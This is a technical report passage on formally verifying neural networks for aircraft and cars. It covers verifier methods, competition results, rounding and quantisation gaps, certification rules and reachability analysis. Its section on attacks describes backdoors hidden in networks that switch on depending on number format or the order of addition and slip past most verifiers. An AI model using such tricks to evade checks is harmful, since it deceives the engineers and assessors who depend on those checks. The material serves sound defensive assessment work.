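Optimisers such as Gurobi handle ReLUs through *mixed-integer programming*, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU has input z, which lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, and output r. A variable c, which must be 0 or 1, selects the case:

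r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·c, r ≤ z − l(1 − c).

These inequalities force r to be 0 when c = 0 and to equal z when c = 1. The optimiser first lets c take fractional values, which makes the problem easy but also allows impossible values of r. The closer l and u are to the true limits, the fewer impossible values remain.

*Bound propagation* gives up exactness for speed. Tools such as CROWN and DeepPoly place one straight line above each ReLU and another below it, as in the example, and carry the resulting bounds through the network. This is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly. The method is sound if the arithmetic is exact, but incomplete, because the bounds may be too loose to show whether the property holds.

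The leading tools combine bound propagation with *branch and bound*. The verifier first tries to prove the property for the whole range of inputs. If the bound is too loose, it splits the problem in two, drops any part where the bound now proves the property, and splits the rest again. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools again ran this combination on graphics processors. The winner was α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), from a team led at the University of Illinois.

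The two Greek letters stand for two improvements to the bounds. The α part adjusts the slopes of the lines automatically, in much the same way as training adjusts weights. In the example, the bound is 2 − a, so the tool would raise a until it reached 1. The β part makes use of the splits. Suppose the tool has split the second ReLU and is working on the case s ≤ 1, where y = s. Plain bound propagation still considers all values of x₁ and x₂ from 0 to 1, so it gives y ≤ 2 even in this case. But 1 − s cannot be negative here, so for any b ≥ 0,

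y ≤ s + b(1 − s).

With b = 1, the right-hand side is 1, and the case is proved.

A verifier can split the range of the inputs instead of the ReLUs. In the example, cutting the square of possible inputs into quarters, and the top right quarter into quarters again, gives seven squares, and interval arithmetic proves y ≤ 1.5 in each. Splitting the inputs works well for a controller with five inputs but not for an image, since halving the range of each of 3,072 pixel values would create 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

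Many verifiers start with methods that need little computation. Christensen and colleagues describe earlier research that compared a network with 304,000 boxes of an ACAS Xu table. DeepPoly checked the boxes first, and two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then worked only on those it had left undecided.

### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Proofs about the ACAS Xu networks were possible in 2017, but they took a long time. The table gives the results that Katz and colleagues reported for six of their ten properties.

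| Property | Result | Total time | Average per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit when the intruder is far away and slow | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 4.6 days for the 41 | 2.7 hours |
| 3: not "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close ahead and approaching | Proved for 42 networks | 7.8 hours | 11 minutes |
| 4: not "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close ahead and slower | Proved for 42 networks | 3.5 hours | 5 minutes |
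| 6: "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away | Proved for 1 network | 50 hours | 50 hours |
| 7: no strong turn when vertical separation is large | No answer for 1 network | – | – |
| 8: "clear of conflict" or "weak left" after a "weak left" with large vertical separation | Violated by 1 network | 11 hours | 11 hours |

Property 3 took about 1,240 splits per network and property 1 about 37,000, both far fewer than the worst case. The violation of property 8 confirmed a mismatch with the lookup table that the developers had already noticed in simulation.

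Run times also depended on the size of the input range the property covered, because a larger range leaves more ReLUs that could take either case. At one of the five points where the team tested robustness, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that no shift of up to 0.01 could change the advisory, and four hours to prove the same for shifts of up to 0.1.

Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once. They joined two copies of a network and checked whether two inputs that differ by at most δ always produce scores that differ by at most ε. This doubles the number of ReLUs and removes the restriction to a small region. They succeeded only with small networks.

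### The Collins Aerospace trial

In April 2023, EASA and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), a report on whether methods like these could provide evidence for certification. Collins's use case is a network that estimates the *remaining useful life* of a mechanical part, such as a bearing, from a series of sensor measurements, so that an airline can replace the part when necessary instead of on a fixed schedule.

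Collins also turned the use case into a benchmark for VNN-COMP. Ladner and colleagues describe its three networks, which have between 60,000 and 262,000 weights and biases and take 400 to 800 inputs. The properties are of three kinds:

- *Robustness.* If 2 to 16 of the inputs change by between 5% and 40%, the estimate must stay within stated limits.
- *Monotonicity.* If a reading shifts in a given direction by 5% to 20%, the estimate must also move in the right direction. For example, stronger signs of wear should not lengthen the predicted life.
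- *If-then rules.* If the inputs lie in certain ranges, the estimate must lie in an expected range.

In the 2026 competition, seven tools solved all 62 problems in this benchmark, proving 45 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 17. The networks are several times larger than those for ACAS Xu, so the result is encouraging for industrial use.

Monotonicity is especially valuable because engineers can specify it from what they already know, such as that a worn bearing does not recover, without knowing the correct estimate for every input. In this benchmark, though, the robustness and monotonicity properties hold only around data points chosen at random from a test set. The network also has an easier role than a controller because it only advises on maintenance.

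Collins attributes its interest to *unintended functionality*, meaning behaviour that no requirement specifies. Structural coverage cannot reveal such behaviour in a network. A proof can partly make up for this by ruling out a particular unintended behaviour throughout a stated range, but only if someone has thought of that behaviour first.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers on the same problems every year since 2020, and its organisers now run all the tools themselves on hardware of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. In 2026 there were 11 teams and 24 benchmarks, containing 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The limits are short, from 20 seconds to several minutes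 for most problems, because the organisers normally allow at most six hours for a whole benchmark.

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the problems, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Its results varied greatly between benchmarks, as these figures from Ladner and colleagues show.

| Benchmark | Weights and biases | Time limit | Proved | Violated | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
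| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining useful life | 60,000–262,000 | 6 minutes on average | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| VGGNet16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

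Checking the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster since 2017. The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. Three tools solved all of them, including those on which Reluplex had timed out. PyRAT, a French tool, proved property 1 for each of the 45 networks in under three seconds, excluding startup time. It ran on a modern graphics processor, but that alone is unlikely to explain a speed-up from hours to seconds. Some of the 47 violations may not be faults, because the competition applies properties 2, 3 and 4 to several networks for which Katz and colleagues did not intend them.

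The overall figure of 94% is weak evidence of how a verifier would perform on a new network. Almost a third of the problems come from a single benchmark of small sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved every problem in that benchmark. It solved 91% of the remaining problems. The people who propose benchmarks also choose how difficult they are, often by removing problems that a simple method can already solve.

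A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 has about 1,800 times as many weights and biases as the larger vision transformer, but α,β-CROWN solved every VGGNet16 problem and left more than a third of the transformer problems undecided. Some of the VGGNet16 properties allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves most of the network's ReLUs with only one possible case. Transformers, the type of network behind most large AI models, contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU.

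### Wrong answers in the competition

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect. The winner gave one, NeuralSAT gave 94, and an early prototype called Agate gave 955. These counts combine false proofs and invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. An invalid counterexample wastes an engineer's time, but a false proof could put a dangerous network into service. False proofs can come from rounding errors or from bugs in the verifier, which the next section covers.

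The competition can miss false proofs, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems. The organisers mark a reported proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may have been better at this task, but the benchmark's creators had already removed nearly all the problems for which they could find counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" would probably have received the same score. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

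Two benchmarks test for false proofs more directly. One builds networks from 3-SAT problems with known solutions, using the same idea as the NP-completeness proof. The other, SoundnessBench, hides counterexamples where common search methods are unlikely to find them. The winner gave its only incorrect answer on SoundnessBench.

Developers at Stony Brook University built the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding assistant. It solved 3,108 problems, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers. However, the absence of recorded errors in a competition cannot establish that a verifier is sound. An engineer who relies on any of these tools for a safety claim needs further evidence about the tool, such as agreement with an independently written verifier.

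### The gap between these networks and those that drive cars

Car makers rarely publish the size of their driving networks, so outsiders cannot measure the gap exactly, but the benchmarks suggest that it is large. VGGNet16, the largest network in the competition, dates from 2014. The benchmark based on YOLO, a well-known family of object detectors, replaces the main part of the original network with a much smaller one to simplify verification. Its input images are 52 by 52 pixels. One frame from an ordinary 1920 by 1080 camera has 767 times as many pixels, and a self-driving car usually has several cameras. The transformer benchmark likewise reduces the number of layers, and the resulting networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

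The properties are also modest. In the YOLO benchmark, the network passes if at least one of its predicted boxes still identifies the same object after a small change to the image. The α,β-CROWN team proved this for 66 of 72 problems. But a car also has to judge distance and motion, and avoid detecting objects that are not there. An end-to-end driving system processes large images with a large network, and nobody can write most of what it should do as inequalities.

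The traffic sign benchmark is the closest to an actual driving task. Its three networks correctly classify between 82% and 96% of German test signs, but no tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. A network can therefore be accurate on test images and still have very little robustness. The violations do not mean that the networks would often fail on the road, because some of the properties allow fairly large changes to the pixels.

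### What a proof leaves out

The most basic limit, which better verifiers cannot remove, is that a proof covers only the property someone wrote down. Verifiers can now decide all ten ACAS Xu properties, but property 3 still allows a turn in the wrong direction and covers only a tiny part of the input range.

Local robustness also does not cover inputs far from the chosen test points. Suppose each of the five ACAS Xu inputs has been scaled to a range of width 1, and a verifier proves that no shift of up to 0.025 changes the advisory at some point. The proof covers a cube with sides of 0.05, which is 0.05⁵ of the input range, or about one part in 3.2 million. An engineer could conceivably cover the whole range with such cubes, which would take about 74 days per network on one machine at two seconds per proof. Many of the proofs would fail even for a correct network, because the correct advisory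 has to change somewhere. The version of robustness that limits changes in the scores avoids that problem.

No such plan is possible for images. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each may shift by 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, the proof covers about one part in 10⁵⁵⁰⁰ of all possible images. That fraction exaggerates the problem, because most possible images are meaningless noise, but nobody can describe the meaningful ones precisely enough to cover them. If a network is provably robust at 66% of 10,000 test images, it is probably robust at about 66% of similar new images, but the proofs do not show which ones.

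### Training networks to be easier to verify

Developers can raise that percentage by *certified training*, which makes provable robustness part of the loss. For each training image, the program calculates bounds on the network's outputs over all the allowed changes to the image, often by interval arithmetic. It then penalises the network if the worst output within those bounds would be a mistake. The networks in one of the new 2026 benchmarks use a mixture:

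loss = (1 − w) × (loss on a deliberately difficult version of the image) + w × (worst loss that the interval bounds allow).

A larger weight w favours networks that are easy to verify over networks that are merely hard to fool.

Training networks in this way lowers their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network classified correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved robustness within 1,000 seconds.

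| Allowed change per pixel (scale of 0 to 255) | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Making the standard network robust to pixel changes of 8 instead of 2 lowered its ordinary accuracy by 26 percentage points. Ordinary training easily exceeds 90% accuracy on the same images. In a car, provable resistance to tiny pixel changes would not justify missing many more pedestrians in normal conditions.

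The wide network in the second row has a certified accuracy almost six points lower than the standard network's, but the verifier also ran out of time on more than twice as many images. If the wide network were robust on all of those, its true robust accuracy would be 74.6%, against at most 72.6% for the standard network. It may be the more robust of the two, although nobody can currently prove it. A team that selects networks by certified accuracy alone could choose the one that is easiest to verify rather than the most robust.

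These figures come from image classifiers and may not apply to controllers. A controller with a few inputs is easier to verify, so its developers have less reason to sacrifice accuracy.

### The case for proofs

Supporters of formal verification can accept most of these limits and still argue that it suits many controllers, because a controller often receives only a few numbers, such as distance and speed, from other parts of the system. The 2026 results for networks of this kind are strong. Nine tools solved all 60 problems for a network of about 200,000 weights and biases that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A second network generates the camera images in this benchmark, so the proofs hold only for images that it can produce. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 problems in a benchmark on adaptive cruise control and all 80 in a benchmark on the stability of a small drone. The drone benchmark concerns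 behaviour over time, which needs more than a proof about single outputs.

Christensen and colleagues are more cautious. They cite a comparison of verification methods for collision avoidance, which concluded that no existing tool was both complete and able to handle large problems. They also point out that researchers have proved selected properties of these networks but have not formally verified that a network agrees with the table across the whole range of inputs. The newer results weaken the first objection for networks as small as those for ACAS Xu, but the second still stands and matters more for a safety claim.

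Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network, so its value does not depend on the quality of the verifier. Engineers can add it to the test set, use it in retraining or exclude the region where it occurs from the ODD. A counterexample can also show that the property itself was wrong, as happened with property 2. A team can therefore learn a lot from attempting proofs even if it never completes one. But failing to find a counterexample before the time limit is much weaker evidence than a proof, and the team should report it as "no answer".

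Omitting formal proofs now seems hard to justify for a small controller with clear requirements, since the tools are free at least for research use and often finish within seconds. For networks like ACAS Xu, the useful next step is to write more demanding properties, such as that the advised turn is in the right direction in all close encounters. For networks that interpret camera images, local robustness is worth measuring, but it should count as a supporting test result, not as proof that the network interprets images correctly.

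## Checking that the deployed code matches the proven model

A verifier proves a property of a mathematical function that uses exact real numbers. An aircraft or car runs a program that only approximates this function, so the property may not hold for the program. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues call this difference the *implementation gap* in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). An assessor needs evidence that the gap is small and that the verifier's proof is correct.

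### Rounding and the order of addition

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Near 100 million, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million. Therefore (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. With 64-bit numbers, the same thing happens at about 9 × 10¹⁵.

A node in an ACAS Xu network adds up to 50 products and a bias, so its result can depend on the order of addition. A single processor core normally adds in a fixed order. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many small units and combines their results in an order that can depend on the chip, the software library and how many inputs it processes at once. *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking network computations, notes that scheduling can also make results vary on deployed systems.

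Rounding can break a property that is true in exact arithmetic. The function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of ReLU, never decreases as x increases. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that the 32-bit floating-point version sometimes decreases. A proof that more wear never increases a part's predicted life could therefore be wrong about the program that computes the prediction.

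### Quantisation, compilers and the code around the network

To save memory and time, developers often *quantise* a network, storing its weights and intermediate values as small whole numbers. An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the steps between them are 1/127, rounding can change each weight by up to 0.004. A node with 50 inputs of size 1 could then be wrong by almost 0.2. The quantised network is effectively a different network, so a proof about the original does not apply to it.

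Compilers cause smaller differences. Many processors can multiply two numbers and add a third in one operation, which rounds once instead of twice, and the compiler determines whether the program uses it. Some processors also keep extra digits until a value moves to memory.

Before compilation, the model usually passes through a converter. The most common exchange format is ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), which describes a network as a graph of standard operators. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) reports 18 versions of the operator set, with 149 additions and 217 updates. Conversion can also involve manual work. Valot, Fabre and colleagues had to adjust every exported model before a code generator would accept it (*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, 2025). For one network, no available generator supported the main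 operator, so they rebuilt the network by hand in another tool.

The proof also leaves out the code that prepares the inputs and interprets the outputs. Property 3 of the ACAS Xu networks covers bearings from −0.06 to 0.06 radians. If the sensor software expresses angles from 0 to 2π, an intruder at −0.05 reaches the network as 6.23, which is outside the proven range. If the final step picks the highest score instead of the lowest, the aircraft follows the worst advisory even though every proof about the scores still holds.

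### Attacks on verified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can invalidate a proof about an ordinary network. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits and small photographs, and checked them with MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming. First, they darkened an image until the verifier could only just prove that no allowed change would cause a mistake. Then they used the verifier to find the allowed change that came closest to causing one. Finally, they made random pixel changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ until rounding errors made the network misclassify an image that the proof covered.

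The team targeted five ways of computing the same type of layer in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Each had its own pattern of rounding errors and needed a separate search. A test on a developer's computer may therefore miss a failure that occurs on the vehicle's computer.

Zombori and colleagues (2021) designed a network that causes numerical errors in the optimiser inside some verifiers, and used it to hide a *backdoor*, a deliberately concealed way of changing the network's behaviour.

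In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) made networks that behave differently on different computers. They added a node that calculates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit, and connected it to a backdoor that changes the network's answers. One such network classified 98.11% of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit.

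Other versions detected the order in which numbers were added. One of them, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, was 0.11% accurate when it received images one at a time and 98.11% accurate when it received ten at once, with the same weights in both cases.

The team then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on these networks:

| Backdoor | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|
| Number format | 10 of 10 |
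| Order of addition, easy to detect | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 10 of 10 |

The hardest backdoor did not activate in any of the eight computing environments the team tried, but other orders of addition would activate it. Some verifiers seem to have caught the harder one by luck, since their methods don't guarantee that they cover every order.

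All these verifiers aim to bound the network's exact mathematical output. Szász and colleagues conclude that this does not make them sound for a deployed network. More precise arithmetic would not help, because the verifier would still check the exact model instead of the deployed program.

The result is most worrying for a company that buys a trained network from a supplier it does not fully trust, because normal training is very unlikely to produce a node like 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. Jia and Rinard's attack on MIPVerify needs no tampering with the network, but it works only where the network is already within a rounding error of changing its answer.

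### Leaving room for rounding errors

One remedy is to prove the property with a margin that covers rounding error. Suppose rounding moves each score in the deployed program by at most ε from its exact value. The gap between two scores can then shrink by at most 2ε, so if a verifier proves that some turn always beats "clear of conflict" by more than 2ε, the program will also prefer that turn.

The difficulty is finding an ε that holds for every input. A standard result in numerical analysis gives a limit for a single sum that is valid for any order of addition. If a program adds n numbers without overflow, the rounding error is at most about

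(n − 1) × u × (the sum of their sizes),

where u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, for 32-bit arithmetic. For 51 numbers no larger than 1, the limit is about 0.00015. For the node 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ it is 4, although the exact answer is only 1, so a reviewer who calculated this limit for every node would notice the backdoor. However, later layers can magnify the errors from earlier ones, and the total for a deep network may be too large to be useful.

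A fixed order of addition allows tighter limits. Szász and colleagues proved that interval arithmetic is sound for a deployed sum if the verifier follows the program's exact order, number format and rounding rules. Aircraft developers can fix all three, but a cloud service usually cannot.

Valot and colleagues, who work at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, measured the difference instead. Their method starts with the room that the trained model has left under each requirement. For example, the largest error of a network that estimates a helicopter's weight was 0.55 on their scale, and the limit was 1.0. The deployed version could therefore differ from the trained one by up to about 0.45 and still meet this requirement. Another requirement was much stricter and allowed a difference of only 0.008. The team compared the outputs on 4,288 test inputs:

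| Version | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, C code on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (standard format) | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | No |

The first row suggests that careful C code can reproduce an ordinary 32-bit network almost exactly. The team did not test 8-bit integers, but judging by the trend, they would fail too unless the developers retrained the network for them. These results are measurements on test inputs, not proofs. Valot and colleagues warn that EASA's plan to verify the implementation on the test set may not be enough.

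Quantisation can also help, because integer addition has no rounding error. The order of addition therefore does not matter as long as the total stays in range. Fifty products of 8-bit integers add up to at most 819,200, which easily fits in a 32-bit integer. Jia and Rinard suggest quantised networks for this reason. The team must then prove the properties for the quantised network itself. Rounding between its layers turns smooth slopes into small steps, which verifiers designed for ReLUs do not model directly.

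Where the specification is a finite table, engineers can avoid the problem by running the finished program on every entry. Testing the roughly 39 million entries for HCAS and VCAS on the target computer would take about 11 hours at one millisecond each. This would check the combined effects of rounding, quantisation and compilation, but only for those exact inputs.

### Whether to trust the verifier

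SoundnessBench, the VNN-COMP benchmark that tests for false proofs, needs well-hidden counterexamples. Many verifiers begin with a quick search for counterexamples, so an easy one would end the run before the proof method started. *SoundnessBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. The developers trained the networks to give wrong answers at the planted points but robust, correct answers at most other inputs. Every property in the competition version is false, so a reported proof probably indicates a bug, according to Kaulen and colleagues.

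Even a counterexample can be disputed if it is close enough to the limit. VNN-COMP used to accept counterexamples that missed its requirements by a small margin, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for disproving it. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required every input to lie exactly within the stated range and ran the network on it in one fixed version of the ONNX software. If the output was within 10⁻⁴ of violating the property, the tool that submitted the counterexample received its points, but the result did not count against a tool that had reported a proof. The organisers acknowledge that the closest cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

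Verifiers can also produce a *certificate*, a record of the proof that a separate program can check. Marabou's certificate is a tree. Each branch splits one ReLU into its two cases, and each end point gives a contradiction that rules out a counterexample in that case. For the earlier proof that y = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) never exceeds 1.5, the certificate would record the split at s = 1 and a contradiction for each case. When s ≤ 1, for instance, a counterexample would need 1.5 < y = s ≤ 1, which is impossible.

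The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and that the arithmetic at each end point is right. It doesn't have to search, so it can be much simpler than the verifier.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) tested a proof checker on 113 properties that Marabou had reported as proved. The checker rejected 77 end points, probably because of numerical errors, although the paper concludes that Marabou's final answers were correct. An assessor should treat a property with a rejected end point as unproved until another method settles that case.

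The checker can have bugs too. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a checker for Marabou's certificates written in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them. The checker relies on such theorems to confirm that each contradiction is real.

Certificates take time to produce and check, and can be very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that their size depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of nodes. Reluplex used about 37,000 splits per network for property 1 of ACAS Xu, so a certificate for the same search would have about 37,000 end points. That size is manageable, but certificates for much harder properties may not be. A certificate also covers only the mathematical network, so the team still has to account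 for rounding in the deployed program.

### What DO-333 and DO-330 allow

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, allows formal analysis to replace some reviews and tests. According to AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards*, the method must be sound. A verifier that is sound only for exact arithmetic meets this condition for the model but not for the program.

A team that replaces unit tests with proofs loses the structural coverage measurements from those tests, so DO-333 adds objectives for such projects. The team must show that the proofs cover each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or unnecessary parts. Military Embedded Systems reports that Airbus and Dassault Aviation have shown how to meet these objectives for conventional software by combining proofs with reviews.

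For a network, the main obstacle to replacing tests with proofs is getting a complete set of requirements. The ten ACAS Xu properties are not a complete set, so proofs of them can only add to the tests. The team also needs evidence about the compiled program. FAS's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) covers how to claim credit for formal methods for compiled code.

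Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it replaces or automates part of the process and nobody checks its output. DO-330 explains how to qualify it, at one of five levels from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

| Tool | What could go wrong | Level C software | Level A software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generator | It puts an error into the program | TQL-3 | TQL-1 |
| Verifier whose result also justifies skipping other work | It misses an error | TQL-5 | TQL-4 |
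| Verifier that only automates one check | It misses an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Certificates could make qualification easier, because if an independent checker confirms every proof, the team can argue that only the checker needs to be qualified. That seems more practical than qualifying a large research tool whose developers keep changing it. A NASA-funded trial of the DO-330 process on two sets of formal methods tools offers a model for qualifying the checker.

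### A precise exchange format

A converter or code generator can preserve a model's meaning only if the exchange format defines it. Valot and colleagues separate this definition into four levels:

1. The mathematical operations.
2. The number format, including what happens on overflow, such as when a program adds 1 to 127 in 8-bit arithmetic.
3. The order of every addition and multiplication, and the formulas that approximate functions such as the exponential.
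4. The use of the processor's registers and arithmetic units.

A program that matches the trained model at all four levels gives identical results, but matching all four takes a lot of work, and the training software changes often. Valot and colleagues found that ONNX provides the first level except for some details, and does not fully provide the second. Loading an ONNX file does not check that the model is valid, so the ONNX project tells developers to run a separate checker.

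A working group called SONNX is writing a safety-related profile of ONNX, a stricter version of the format for critical systems. In *SONNX*, Jenn says the group aims to meet industrial safety needs without departing from the ONNX standard. SONNX's *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* shows the approach for a small set of operators, including addition and the sigmoid function. Each operator has a description in words, mathematics and examples. The developers translate this description into the language of a proof tool called Why3, prove that a lower-level version matches the mathematical definition, and generate C code from that version. The team still needs evidence that the compiler translates the C code correctly.

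### Traceable code with a known running time

ACETONE, a code generator from ONERA, Airbus and the University of Toulouse, turns a trained network into plain C code. De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (*ACETONE*, 2022) designed it so that reviewers can trace the code to the description of the network and check, for instance, that the program uses the right weights in the right layers.

*Automatic predictable C code generation of machine learning models for avionics systems* reports one test in which the C version of a 32-bit network differed from the original by at most 6 × 10⁻⁸. For an integer network with five inputs and five outputs, as in an ACAS Xu network, the C version matched the original exactly.

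The code also has to finish on time, so engineers calculate a *worst-case execution time*, an upper limit on how long the program can take. Simple C code for a ReLU network suits this analysis because it performs nearly the same operations for every input. The calculated limit for the integer network was 91 million processor cycles, or about 0.09 seconds at one billion cycles per second.

Larger networks may need several processor cores. In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) assigned the layers of an image network to four cores on a fixed schedule. Each layer keeps its original sequential code, so its order of addition should not change from run to run. The calculated limit on running time fell by only 8%, from 29 billion cycles to 26.8 billion, because two early layers that the team did not split between cores account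 for more than 80% of the work.

These limits do not apply directly to the team's hardware. The timing tool did not support their four-core chip, so they calculated the limits for a different processor. They also did not study in detail how much the cores slow each other down when using the same memory, and added a safety margin instead. In one of ten runs on the real chip, one layer took far longer than usual. A few timing tests could easily miss such a delay, so the safety margin needs its own justification.

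### A checklist for assessors

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Are these the verified weights? | Matching digital fingerprints of the verified file and the installed one | A conversion step with no record |
| Does the proof cover the installed number format? | A proof for that format, or a margin larger than a justified error limit | A proof for 32-bit numbers and an 8-bit product |
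| Is the order of addition fixed? | Generated code and compiler settings, with repeated runs giving identical outputs | Results that change with the number of inputs processed at once |
| Is the surrounding code correct? | Tests of units, angle conventions, scaling, network selection and the choice of advisory | Tests that feed prepared values straight into the network |
| Is the proof itself reliable? | A checked certificate, or agreement between independently written verifiers | One tool's answer, or a time-out counted as a pass |
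| Do the tools need qualification? | A decision for each converter, code generator, verifier and checker | An unqualified tool whose output nobody checks |
| Does the program behave the same on the target? | Comparisons on the real processor, including inputs near the limits of each property | Tests on a desktop computer only |
| Will it always finish on time? | A worst-case limit for that processor, including delays from other cores | The longest time seen in a few runs |
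| What happens after an update? | A list of proofs and tests to repeat when the weights, compiler, library or processor changes | A new compiler version with the old evidence |

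## Proving that the controlled vehicle stays safe

Proofs about a network's outputs treat each input separately, but a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft responds to each. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes how a vertical collision-avoidance network can fail to prevent a collision even when each advisory is reasonable for the aircraft's position at the time. When an intruder is slightly above, the network advises a descent. If the pilot reacts late and is still following an earlier advisory to climb, the aircraft may rise above the intruder. The network then advises a climb, but by then the pilot may have started to descend. These delays and reversals can keep the aircraft near the intruder's altitude until the two collide.

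### What a closed-loop proof adds

A claim about the closed loop needs five things besides the network:

- a *plant model*, the equations that predict the vehicle's next state from its current state and the control action
- a limit on sensing error
- the delay between a measurement and the vehicle's response
- the set of starting states
- a time horizon, unless the claim covers all future time.

Measurement delay alone can make a car leave its lane. Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane, and at each step the controller moves it sideways by u = −1.5x. The next position is x + u = −0.5x, so its distance from the centre halves every step. If the controller instead applies the same rule to the measurement from one step earlier, a car that starts 1 metre off centre moves to −0.5, −2, −1.25, 1.75 and then 3.625 metres, which is outside its lane.

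### Computing the reachable set

The reachable set contains every state the system can reach from its starting states. A tool computes it step by step. At each step, the tool bounds the actions the network could choose for the current set of states, then uses the plant model to compute a set containing every possible next state. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state up to the time horizon, the system is safe for that period. The computed sets are usually larger than the true ones, so one that contains an unsafe state may be a false alarm.

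The main difficulty is that the overestimate grows with each step. Suppose x is a car's offset from the middle of its lane, between −1 and 1, and the controller applies u = −0.5x. The next state is x + u = 0.5x, which lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. A tool that treats x and u as independent adds their ranges, [−1, 1] and [−0.5, 0.5], and gets [−1.5, 1.5]. That range allows for x = 1 together with u = 0.5, but this controller outputs −0.5 when x = 1. After three steps, the tool's bound on the offset is 1.5³ = 3.375, while the true bound is 0.5³ = 0.125, so the tool cannot rule out a crash even though the car is settling in the middle of its lane.

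The remedy is to describe the set in a way that keeps the connection between x and u. Write x = e, where e lies between −1 and 1. Then u = −0.5e, and the sum is 0.5e, which is exact. Tools use several extensions of this idea:

- A *zonotope* describes each state as a centre plus fixed vectors, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. Linear equations keep it exact. For a ReLU, the tool encloses the function between straight lines and adds a new factor for the error. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products of factors and can therefore follow curved sets.
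- A *star set* also puts linear inequalities on the factors. The tool can then treat a ReLU exactly by splitting the set into the ReLU's two cases, but the number of sets can double each time. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, uses star sets.
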